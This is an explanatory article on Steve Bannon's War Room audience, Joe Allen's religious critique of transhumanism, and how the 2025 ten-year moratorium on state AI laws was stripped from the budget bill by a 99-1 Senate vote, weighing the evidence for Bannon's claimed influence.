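# Steve Bannon's War Room Posse and populist-right opposition to transhumanism and AI

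## The War Room audience and Joe Allen's case against transhumanism, 2019 to 2024

Steve Bannon, a former chief strategist to Donald Trump, started the American political talk show *War Room* in October 2019. He calls his audience the "War Room posse" and gives them tasks such as joining the local party committee or calling a senator's office. Since 2021 the show has also regularly attacked large AI companies and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind. Many of the ideas behind these attacks come from Joe Allen, a contributor who wrote *Dark Aeon* (2023).

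The War Room audience and Allen's ideas faced a large test in 2025, when Republicans in Congress wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The plan relied on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Bannon was among those who fought it, and the Senate dropped it by 99 votes to 1, as Nicky Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. By then Bannon had been training his listeners in this kind of politics for four years, and Allen had been warning them about transhumanism for about as long.

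### The show and its posse

Bannon broadcasts from a basement studio near the Capitol, four hours a day on weekdays and two on Saturdays. The show is released as a podcast and as video on the channel Real America's Voice. Spotify dropped it in November 2020 after Bannon made violent remarks about Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious-disease official, and Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI. YouTube closed the show's account on January 8, 2021, after Rudy Giuliani, a guest, blamed Democrats for the attack on the Capitol two days before. The show continued without either platform, and guest hosts filled in while Bannon spent four months in prison for contempt of Congress in 2024.

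It is hard to know how many people listen to War Room. In 2021 Bannon claimed more than 400,000 listeners, a figure ProPublica could not verify (*Heeding Steve Bannon's Call, Election Deniers Organize to Seize Control*). ABS-CBN News' *US podcast misinformation goes largely unchecked* gives a total of more than 135 million downloads by mid-2023. Because Bannon puts out as many as four episodes a day, that probably works out to some tens of thousands of downloads per episode, not counting people who watch the video. Valerie Wirtschafter, who audited political podcasts for Brookings' *Audible reckoning* (2023), found data on reach so scarce that she counted hosts' social media followers instead.

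There is better evidence of how listeners respond when Bannon asks them to do something. The clearest case before 2025 is the "precinct strategy". Precinct officers, the lowest-ranking officials in an American party, knock on doors and make phone calls, but in some states they also have a say in who works at the polls and who sits on election boards. Daniel Schultz, an Arizona activist, had been urging conservatives to fill these posts for more than a decade, and hardly anyone had listened. When he began to explain the idea on *War Room* in December 2020, Bannon cut him off. In February 2021, with Trump out of office, Bannon had him back and told the audience to fill the posts.

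Bannon asked listeners to take on one small, concrete job, that of "precinct committeeman". He brought Schultz back on the show at least eight more times. Other far-right programmes picked up the plan, including several that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, and Schultz joined organisers from around the country on weekly video calls. The show then broadcast the recruits' results. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon's guests tout precinct committeemen “chatrooms” to “take over” Broward County* (2021) transcribes a September 2021 broadcast in which a Florida organiser announced that 113 people were signing up that night, a record for the county committee, and credited the show. When newcomers swept the party convention in Greenville, South Carolina, Bannon called it a prairie fire and thanked "the MAGA posse".

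ProPublica contacted Republican leaders in 65 counties to check whether Bannon's campaign was having an effect. Of these, 41 reported an unusual rise in sign-ups since the campaign began, with at least 8,500 new precinct officers between them. ProPublica looked for a similar rise among Democrats and found none. In Fort Worth, callers kept asking the county chairman how to become a "precinct committeeman". Texas calls the post "precinct chair", so the callers had evidently picked up the phrase elsewhere, and the chairman concluded that "those podcasts actually paid off".

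The reporters chose competitive counties that far-right media had already discussed as targets, so their count can't be scaled up to the country's 3,000 counties. Parties that lose the presidency also often gain activists, as happened with the tea party after 2008. Higher turnout at local meetings does not always win larger contests. Participation in South Carolina's local party meetings roughly doubled, from 4,296 people in 2019 to 8,524 in 2021, but Lin Wood, the lawyer whom many of the newcomers wanted as state chairman, won only about 30 percent of the delegates. ProPublica's *Trump Just Endorsed an Oath Keeper's Plan to Seize Control* quotes a later email in which Trump urged supporters to become precinct committeemen, giving the plan a much more prominent backer than Bannon.

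The same reporting gives a partial picture of the posse, or of its most active members. Many had never taken part in party politics. Local chairmen described people who believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election and who wanted to change how their counties ran the next one. Some believed in QAnon, and some had marched to the Capitol on January 6.

That belief about 2020 was false, and *War Room* listeners heard it often. For the Brookings audit, Wirtschafter collected 36,603 episodes of 79 political talk shows, chosen using Apple's popularity charts and recommendations. Software transcribed the episodes and scored passages from zero to one for how closely their wording matched passages in 17,061 fact checks by PolitiFact and Snopes. Wirtschafter also searched the transcripts for keywords about election fraud and Covid. At least two people read every keyword match and every passage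 that scored above 0.5. They counted an episode only if the host endorsed a false or unsubstantiated claim, presented it favourably or let a guest make it unchallenged. They counted about one in twenty episodes across the whole sample and nearly one in five episodes of *War Room*, the highest rate of any show.

This is a rate per episode, so the number of Bannon's broadcasts does not explain it. A single claim was enough to flag an episode, so the rate does not mean that a fifth of what he says is false. The keyword lists also covered two subjects that Bannon returned to often, which made the method more likely to catch him than a host with other interests. Wirtschafter tested the objection that fact-checkers pick on conservatives. Conservative figures had made 928 of the checked claims that came up on the podcasts and liberal figures 254, a ratio of nearly four to one. But hosts repeated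 conservatives' false claims 681 times and liberals' 16 times, and an elevenfold gap remained after she corrected for the imbalance. Bannon called the report a "badge of honor", according to Boing Boing's *Steve Bannon is top liar of all talk show hosts* (2023).

The audit contains almost nothing about AI. Its data end in January 2022, and its keyword closest to Allen's subject was "microchip". The show's bad record on elections and vaccines is a reason to check what it broadcasts about technology, but that record cannot establish whether Allen is right.

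### What Allen means by transhumanism

Allen came from outside politics. For his master's degree at Boston University he looked at religion through human evolution and cognitive science, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. He made his living as a rigger, hanging equipment in arenas for concerts and cage fights, until Covid shut that business down. In 2021 he was living in a van and writing against technology for far-right and far-left outlets when Bannon's producer called to invite him onto the show. Bannon soon hired him. An early broadcast, described in Salvo's *Bot Dreams*, shows how he brought conservatives to his subject. He started with leaked Google material on critical race theory, already a grievance on the right, then moved on to how much Google knows about everyone and how far it controls what they see.

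Allen defines transhumanism very broadly. In the book he calls it "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", and he says that it now consists of billions of people using smartphones and will later involve wiring brains to AI. In a passage that Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) reproduces, he adds that it is ultimately a spiritual matter. The philosopher Max More, who gave the word its modern sense in 1990, defines it in *True Transhumanism, Part 1* as a philosophy and a movement whose members want science and technology to carry intelligent life past its present human form and limits. Allen's definition also includes smartphone users who don't hold that view.

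This definition suits a broadcaster because most listeners have phones, while brain implants are remote from their lives. Unlike More's version, it also covers people who are changed by a technology without ever having agreed to the philosophy behind it. But it is too broad. If using a smartphone counts as merging with the Machine, it is hard to see why wearing a pacemaker or keeping a diary would not, and Allen needs some way to say which tools are dangerous. The gap between his two stages is also huge. In a 2023 essay for Chronicles, a conservative magazine, he reported that surgeons had put true brain-computer interfaces into just over 50 patients. He is open about his doubts in the essay, writing that each time he decides transhumanism is a cargo cult, "another load of real cargo arrives".

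### AI as a religion

Allen's central argument is that transhumanism functions as a religion. In 2022 he wrote that credulous elites "have been ensnared by a techno-religion" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022), and he gives his reasoning most compactly in The American Spectator's *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* (2024). He argues that traditional religions place higher minds, such as God, angels and buddhas, above the human one, while someone who believes only in atoms and evolution must take the human brain as the highest intelligence known. But people still want a higher power, so unbelievers set out to build a god they could talk to in the form of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

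Before Allen, scholars of religion had already described transhumanism as a secular faith that takes over older themes such as salvation and the end of the world. Allen added a mass audience and many quotations from people with money and power.

The quotations vary a good deal in what they prove, but some are as damning as Allen thinks. Guillaume Verdon, who started the "effective accelerationist" movement for faster AI development, wrote that the movement was "a form of spirituality" for him and that he hoped it might fill a "religion-shaped void". Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", predicted that compared with the coming minds "we will be the apes, then the roaches, and finally the bacteria". Elon Musk has said that people will need brain implants to keep up with superintelligence. Readers can take these statements seriously without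 trusting Allen or Bannon, because the men made them in public.

Some of Allen's other evidence is weaker. He emphasises a 2013 blog post in which Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, wrote that the most successful founders are on a mission to create something closer to a religion. Altman was writing about start-ups, two years before OpenAI existed. Allen's source for the report that Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks it "speciesist" to favour humans over digital life is Musk, who was setting up a rival AI company at the time. Allen also writes in Chronicles that transhumanists mean to use social engineering to cleanse cultures of "maladaptive norms", but he names no one who proposed it.

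The book's title draws on Gnosticism. The Gnostics, religious dissenters of the ancient world, taught that a lesser, ignorant god made the material universe. In one of their myths, Sophia, an "aeon" or divine being, wanders out of the eternal light and gives birth to this god, a half-blind creature who mistakes himself for God. Goertzel's humanoid robot, to which Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship in 2017, is also called Sophia. Allen sees the myth repeating itself, with half-blind makers producing half-blind digital gods, though the shared name is not evidence of this. He acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect, because Gnostics wanted to leave matter behind through inner knowledge, while transhumanists want to force the mind into machinery. He calls this "an inversion of an inversion".

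Allen is inconsistent about whether all this is a plot. In Chronicles he says that the situation is "less like a conspiracy and more like collective dementia", and most of his evidence fits that better. He describes Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Musk racing one another to build the same thing, which is roughly the opposite of coordination. In The American Spectator he attacks the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen, but warns readers against seeing Andreessen as a globalist, because he is a nationalist and an anti-communist. Yet Allen also says that Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum turned a fringe philosophy into "a global corporate agenda" when he spoke in 2016 of a fusion of the physical, digital and biological worlds. By the end of the Chronicles essay, Allen describes the technology companies as manipulating politics and the financial system and hypnotising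 young and old. Schwab's speech and the executives' attendance at his meetings are on the record, but Allen only infers that they act on a common plan, and he offers little evidence for it beyond the fact that they say similar things.

### The transhumanists answer

On October 15, 2023, soon after the book came out, Allen debated three opponents online at the invitation of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. They were More; Natasha Vita-More, who directs the organisation; and Nell Watson, who lectures on machine intelligence and its ethics. *Philosophy* (2023), Humanity+'s notice of the debate, describes Allen as Bannon's "attack dog".

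In the same notice, Humanity+ gave its basic reply that technology is a tool, that people have always used tools to overcome their limits, and that a tool can be useful without being worshipped. IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, had argued similarly in 2013 that transhumanists hold no services and have neither the closed ranks nor the commanding leaders of a cult. These points are true, but most of them don't address Allen's claim, which is about what the belief does for the believer. Verdon, for one, agrees with him on that. The weakness in Allen's argument is that if whatever gives people purpose and a hoped-for future counts as a religion, then so do nationalism and many political movements, including *War Room*'s. Calling transhumanism a religion therefore doesn't show what is wrong with it in particular.

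Allen needs his own faith for that. "The problem is that God does exist," he writes in The American Spectator. In his interview with Woolf, where he describes himself as a "heterodox Christian", he calls building AI one of the most blasphemous things a person could do. Readers who share his belief in God may find this decisive. Allen also told Woolf that even an atheist should be disturbed by an attempt to create a de facto God. He has a point, but an atheist would object because such a thing might be dangerous or beyond control, not because it is idolatrous.

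More argues instead that Allen has the wrong target. He writes that transhumanism seeks continual improvement, not paradise, and has nothing to do with technocratic globalism or a machine god that would rule over people. He also distinguishes it from belief in the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence quickly surpasses human understanding. This is a fair account of what More has taught since 1990. Allen partly concedes the point when he calls transhumanism "comparatively tame" next to posthumanism, whose followers expect artificial minds to replace us, but he still groups all these views under one heading.

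But *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly article on these imagined futures, describes transhumanism as a field full of schisms and calls More's attempt to guard one essential version futile. Transhumanists also disagree about who represents them. In an earlier essay, *H+: True Transhumanism*, published by Metanexus, More complained that a critic had mentioned only Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil and so left readers with a distorted picture. Yet IEET lists Kurzweil, who expects humans and machines to merge by 2045, alongside More among the movement's respected thinkers. More wins the argument about the definition, but that does little to weaken Allen's case. Allen could fairly answer that Kurzweil worked at Google and Musk owns a brain-implant company, and that their beliefs will matter more to the public than More's.

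Allen shares some concerns with transhumanists. In *Transhumanist Values*, Nick Bostrom accepts that enhancement could widen inequality and erode things that people neglect in the pursuit of gain, such as meaningful relationships, and he says that thoughtful transhumanists take these risks very seriously. Allen complains that the movement's wealthy backers don't take them seriously.

### Control, Kaczynski and a plan to stay human

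Several of Allen's worries do not depend on religion. He writes in the book that fear of deadly AI could easily become an excuse to "clamp down on freedom" and build a technocratic system, meaning rule by experts and their machines. He thinks this is already happening with Covid policy and climate policy. The general warning is reasonable, since governments do use emergencies to gain powers. The examples are much less convincing, because they require the emergency to be mainly a pretext, and a real virus killed a great many people. The worry also makes Allen an awkward advocate for regulation, because an agency strong enough to stop a dangerous AI system would look a lot like the technocratic system he fears.

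Allen took another part of his thinking from Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to universities and business executives. Allen found Kaczynski's manifesto in his community college's writing lab in the late 1990s, and he says in the book that "Uncle Ted made more sense than any peacenik or techie cares to admit". The manifesto treats industrial society as a single system that sets people against nature and that nobody can reform piece by piece. Allen points out that Kurzweil, himself a transhumanist, granted that Kaczynski was right about how deeply technology's benefits and risks are entangled. That is a decent reply to anyone who would dismiss the diagnosis because of the murders. But if the good cannot be separated from the bad, Allen, like Kaczynski, has no obvious place to stop short of giving up technology altogether.

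More recently Allen has talked about an "inverse singularity", the point where human intellect and creativity collapse because people have come to rely on AI for what they know. The term reverses Kurzweil's Singularity, the point where machine intelligence takes off. This is the easiest of Allen's ideas for a sceptic to accept, because it doesn't depend on a god or a conspiracy and could come true even if superintelligence never arrived. So far Allen mostly asserts it, but researchers could test it by measuring what people can still do unaided after years of relying on AI.

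Allen's book ends with an appendix called "My 55-Point Plan to Stay Human", whose remedies are modest given how much change he expects. It advises readers to say hello to their neighbours and buy a flip phone, though it also calls for secure borders, which no reader can arrange alone. Allen had already seen the weakness of private refusal. He wrote in Chronicles that those who hold to their traditions and reject the new technologies will find that the technologies "shape the world without us", while those who accept them will be transformed, and "there may be no middle path". Buying a flip phone doesn't address that problem, but pressure on legislators might, and Bannon already had an audience that knew how to apply it.

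## The defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws, December 2024 to July 2025

Bannon's first big fight with Trump's new allies in the technology industry was about immigration, and he lost it. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, picked the Indian-born investor Sriram Krishnan as an adviser on AI, and activists on the right attacked Krishnan for wanting more skilled immigration. Elon Musk defended the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire foreign specialists. Bannon called the programme a scam, but Trump sided with Musk. In January 2025 Bannon told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that he would have Musk out of Trump's circle by inauguration day, but Musk attended the inauguration and then led a drive to cut the federal workforce.

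The quarrel set the nationalist wing of Trump's coalition (the MAGA populists) against the technology right (the investors, founders and officials around Trump who want fast AI development and light regulation). The populists did better once the fight moved inside the government. Tina Nguyen's July 2025 account for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, describes populists in the White House persuading Trump that Musk's people were disloyal, which started Musk's fall from favour. After Trump fired the Librarian of Congress and the head of the Copyright Office, the populists also got government lawyers hostile to the large technology companies into the vacant jobs. Bannon's listeners had no part in these disputes, but they could take part in the moratorium fight because senators had to vote on it.

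### A ten-year pause inside a budget bill

The idea came from the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank. In testimony to Congress in June 2024, R Street's Adam Thierer (2024) proposed a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing in May 2025. That month, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a version to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the package of tax cuts and spending that Trump wanted to sign by July 4.

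The first House text, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Republicans softened the ban a little before the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that they exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, partly to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

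The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, listed the laws at stake in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. She opposed the moratorium and chose her examples accordingly. Utah makes some businesses tell customers when they are dealing with an AI. Montana lets political candidates sue over deceptive deepfakes. Seventeen states, including Texas and Tennessee, let people opt out of automated profiling. A prosecutor could still have charged someone who spread a sexual deepfake, but the victim could have lost the right to sue under state law. Cantwell thought that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices, might also become unenforceable. Many of these laws came from Republican states, which made it hard to present the moratorium as a check on California.

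Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so with 53 Republicans, a separate moratorium bill would have needed at least seven Democrats. Supporters instead put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd rule bars a provision from such a bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws has hardly any effect on the budget.

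Cruz responded on June 5 with text that let states share $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in places without them. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian accepted this version on June 22. Three days later, according to the Center for American Progress, the committee published a revision that relabelled the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the broadband money.

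Cruz's office insisted that the pause was voluntary because a state could decline the new money. *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the condition applied only to the $500 million. But in *The AI Moratorium*, Charlie Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the legal research group LawAI, pointed to a clause that let the Commerce Department take back grants from any state that broke the terms, with no limit on which grants. A state that accepted its slice of the $500 million, on average $10 million, and later enforced an AI law covered by the pause could therefore lose its share of the $42.45 billion that BEAD had already committed. Bannon afterwards called the plan a cruel choice between protecting people from AI and giving them rural internet. That is somewhat too strong, because a state that refused the new money would generally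 have kept the old. But Bullock and Arnold also found that if the department took back old money for some other reason, such as waste, even a state that had refused the new money could regain the old money only by accepting the pause.

The case for a single national rule had some merit. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures pending around the country and warned that they would hurt new businesses most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, made the same point about small companies and added that state legislators grow attached to their own laws and then resist a federal one, as they had with privacy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* collected statements from manufacturers and retailers backing the provision. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his AI adviser,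 the investor David Sacks, supported it as a way to stay ahead of China.

The moratorium would have restricted state AI laws before Congress had passed a federal one. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, but the European Union had passed a common AI law first. Congress had no date for writing one, and the moratorium would have removed much of the pressure to do so. The opponents' name for the plan, "AI amnesty", suited a talk show but was an exaggeration, since Cruz's side could fairly reply that states would have kept their ordinary laws against fraud and other harms.

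### The opposition before the last weekend

Woolf notes that the opposition formed mostly after the House had voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia and one of Trump's best-known supporters at the time, admitted on June 3 that she had not known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill. "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," she wrote on X. She promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium. The House had passed it by one vote, so her switch could have defeated it, although some of the Republicans who had missed or opposed the first vote might have supported it the second time.

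Republican resistance began before Greene's post brought in the right-wing media. In May, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said at a Senate hearing on deepfakes that "we can't call for a moratorium on these things" until Congress passed something that overrode state law. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right Republicans, wrote in June that it wanted the provision removed. Josh Hawley of Missouri, another senator hostile to large technology companies, also opposed it.

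*War Room* was covering the moratorium at least a week before the final vote. On June 23 Bannon hosted Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs an advocacy group called the Article III Project and can text Trump directly. Axios (2025) quotes Davis telling Bannon that the moratorium would allow large technology companies to censor conservatives. The argument was weak, since none of the state laws on Cantwell's list deals with political censorship, but it linked a dull clause in a budget bill to a grievance that listeners already had. Hawley went on the show the next day and vowed to get the provision removed, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

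Elected officials in the states did at least as much. On June 27 Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in a letter to the party's leaders in Congress. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists signers from Alaska to South Carolina, including the governor of Tennessee. They praised the bill's tax cuts and border money but complained that one small portion "threatens to undo all the work states have done" on AI (*Republican governors*, 2025). State attorneys general of both parties also objected, and Blackburn and Nguyen both put their number at 37. The figure of 40 that also circulates comes from a joint letter whose signers included attorneys general of US territories, which probably explains the difference.

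The Heritage Foundation, the largest conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium, as did children's safety groups, unions and churches. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Cruz's own state of Texas, wrote to ask him to drop it. She had just helped pass a child-protection law that touched on AI, and she told Woolf that the moratorium would undo it.

On Friday, June 27, Blackburn's office told Axios that she would offer an amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill (*Scoop*, 2025). She had spent the week trying and failing to get Cruz to shorten the moratorium and exempt certain laws. Bannon's later phone call therefore had to bring her back to her Friday position, rather than turn a supporter of the moratorium into an opponent.

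### June 30 and July 1

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn moved away from that position and agreed with Cruz to cut the pause from ten years to five and to exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. She hoped the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Trump reportedly approved the deal. With Blackburn's support, Republicans seemed to have the votes even if Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed it.

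At 9:55 that evening LawAI published an analysis of the new wording by its lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025). *The AI Moratorium* concluded that the deal probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The text listed those laws as exempt, but only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court could perhaps read the condition as applying only to the last item in the list, judge-made common law. Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely, because of where the drafters had put a comma and because common law is too general to single out AI. Even if they were wrong, companies would have had grounds to sue.

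The next day, the R Street Institute defended the compromise in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* as a modest clarification that only added a few named examples to the general laws already exempt. But the earlier text had no such test for general laws, and a senator who had spent years on these protections had reason to worry about a phrase that courts would have to interpret.

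Nguyen's account of the next 20 hours is the fullest, and much of it rests on what Bannon and Davis told her. At 8 am on Monday, Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon hesitated because he had a long list of other things in the bill to push senators on, and he assumed Blackburn's agreement had settled the matter. Davis told him the compromise was terrible and "actually worse than the original." The compromise had halved the length of the pause, but Davis had a point about the scope of the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock warned that the new test might strip protection from general laws, such as those on data privacy, which the earlier wording had left alone.

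Bannon, Davis and other guests spent hours on the air that day urging viewers to call their senators about the "AI amnesty". As soon as Davis finished his morning hour, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. By his account, he told her that "our audience loves you and we have your back" and offered as many calls and messages as she needed. Other people were lobbying her too. Advocacy groups spent Monday passing the LawAI analysis to Senate leaders. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes Cantwell calling the compromise another giveaway to technology companies.

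By 2 pm lobbyists for the moratorium were hearing that Blackburn would try to strip it after all. "Thought we were good on the amendment, but who knows," one of them texted Nguyen. The Senate was by then in a vote-a-rama, when senators can force votes on as many amendments to a budget bill as they like. Around 6 pm Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had dropped the deal, but a Republican aide told reporters she had not. Two hours later Blackburn confirmed that she had, calling the text unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). At 9 pm she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely, and Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, signed on.

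Cruz's remaining hope was Trump. Lobbyists expected the president to endorse the moratorium at 1 am, which would have given Republicans a reason to hold together. Davis had been telling Trump's staff to keep out of it. By his own account in AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, he also texted Trump himself to advise neutrality, despite pressure in the other direction from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Trump made no statement, and Cruz gave up and asked his colleagues to vote for Blackburn's amendment. It passed 99 to 1 at about 4:30 am, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

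### How much the posse mattered

The lopsided total is well known but not very informative. An amendment needs a majority and fails on a tie, so if all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to pass the amendment. Hawley and Paul already opposed the moratorium, Blackburn's support brought the count to 50, and Collins's brought it to 51. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska also joined as a cosponsor, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. After that, the other Republicans were choosing whether to go on record for an unpopular measure that had already lost.

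Nguyen treats the 52 Republican votes for the amendment as evidence of the populists' power. But one of those votes came from Cruz, who wrote the provision and still wanted it. His vote isn't evidence that Bannon persuaded him, and the votes of colleagues who followed him are not much better evidence of Bannon's influence. Tillis, the only senator to vote against the amendment, had just announced his retirement and had no more elections to fear. Retirement alone doesn't explain why he defied the callers, though, because Mitch McConnell was also retiring and voted for the amendment.

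Davis told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators" and that "We lit up their Senate switchboards, all day and all night." Spread evenly over 100 senators, that is 90 contacts per office, or between four and five an hour from Davis's call to Bannon at 8 am until the vote. If only the 53 Republicans were contacted, it is about 170 each, or eight an hour. Staff would notice that many, but they wouldn't overwhelm a switchboard. The numbers are smaller still in the states that mattered. If the callers were spread around the country like the population, about 60 of them lived in Tennessee and about a dozen in Maine, Collins's state.

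The even spread is an assumption, and Blackburn could have received far more than her share. The count may also leave out people who called without telling Davis's group. But both figures are round and come from the man who ran the campaign, and the posse wasn't the only group calling. The Writers Guild of America East was also giving out the Senate's number that afternoon, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

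So the claim that Bannon won the fight depends much more on his call to Blackburn than on his audience's calls. He has some evidence that his call mattered. He announced her reversal two hours before she did, when a Republican aide was still denying it, and he says she had just told him. This shows that he was in close touch with her, though a senator who had made up her mind for other reasons might also tell a friendly broadcaster first. Her wording is weaker evidence. On June 27 her spokesperson talked about protecting "creators, kids, and all individuals". On June 30 she said that the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis had added conservatives to the argument a week earlier, but the complaint was common enough on the right that she may not have got it from him.

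After Nguyen's article appeared, Blackburn's spokesperson Audrey Cook disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to back out. Blackburn's own account, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), credits the attorneys general and the governors and never mentions Bannon. These denials are weak evidence, because a senator has reason not to admit that a podcaster changed her mind. But her stated reason, that the language did not protect the people it was supposed to protect, is almost exactly what Arnold and Bullock had found on Sunday night. She had also objected to the moratorium on the same grounds in May, long before Bannon offered her anything. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, endorsed her amendment in a release from her office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

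The two explanations can both be true. The legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and Bannon's offer made leaving safer at a time when Trump wanted the bill passed within days. That protection mattered to her because five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee, and she would have to face Republican primary voters of the kind who listen to *War Room*.

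Some people with no stake in Bannon's reputation credited him. Jason Van Beek, who handles government affairs for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nguyen that "It basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe" it on the show. Van Beek's account is more credible than Davis's because he could have claimed the win for groups like his own. But he was also on the winning side, and it helped his cause if Republicans thought their voters had punished the industry's friends. Republican staff and lobbyists on the losing side, who were watching the votes closely, also told Nguyen that the defeat was entirely Bannon and Davis's doing. The two men can't have been entirely responsible, because Hawley, Paul and Collins all had reasons of their own.

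Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, gives much of the credit to LawAI and to the advocacy groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had built the coalition and pushed the legal analysis on Monday. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes widespread opposition from governors, legislators, unions, faith groups and more than 100 consumer and children's organisations. Without that earlier work, Blackburn would have had no exemptions to negotiate, and the deal would probably not have been fragile enough to collapse in a day.

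Trump's silence is harder to explain. If he had endorsed the moratorium at 1 am, Blackburn might have wavered again. Davis says he asked for neutrality, and Trump did stay neutral, but nobody in the White House has confirmed that Davis was the reason. Trump also had another obvious motive, since Greene had threatened to vote against the whole bill over this one clause and the House had passed it by a single vote. The White House said afterwards only that he fully supported the version the Senate had passed.

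Bannon and Davis probably did influence the outcome, mainly because they were well connected and reached a wavering senator, and perhaps a president, at the right time. Their audience probably helped by making their offers and warnings credible, much more than through the 9,000 contacts. Bannon made a larger claim, calling the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution.

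Joe Allen's warnings about machine gods played almost no part in the moratorium's defeat. Greene did write that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years, but the arguments that changed votes were about children, singers and the rights of states. A writer for Transformer thought a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like the California bill SB 1047 that the governor vetoed in 2024, would probably have passed. Blackburn wanted Congress to first pass her own bills on children's safety, AI copies of artists and online privacy, and to let those override state laws, so she did not object to preemption itself. Within days of the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he would look for another way to preempt state AI laws.

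## Disputes with the White House and pro-AI Republicans since July 2025

In November 2025, four months after the Senate removed the moratorium, Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws. Trump had made no public statement about the first attempt, but this time he openly backed preemption. That was awkward for Bannon, who wanted to stop the policy without attacking the president.

### Bannon's case against the AI companies

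Closing the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, Bannon said AI "could have tremendous upsides", but he compared it to a bottomless pit and said that nobody understands the downside. His main complaint is that a handful of companies are building it with almost no rules. NBC News Clone's *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reports that he said on *War Room* that anyone who wants a licence to do nails on Capitol Hill faces more regulation than the powerful AI companies. He is right that a manicurist needs a licence and an AI developer does not. The usual reply is that ordinary law already covers AI, and Attorney General Todd Blanche took that view when he opposed new AI laws in September 2026 (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

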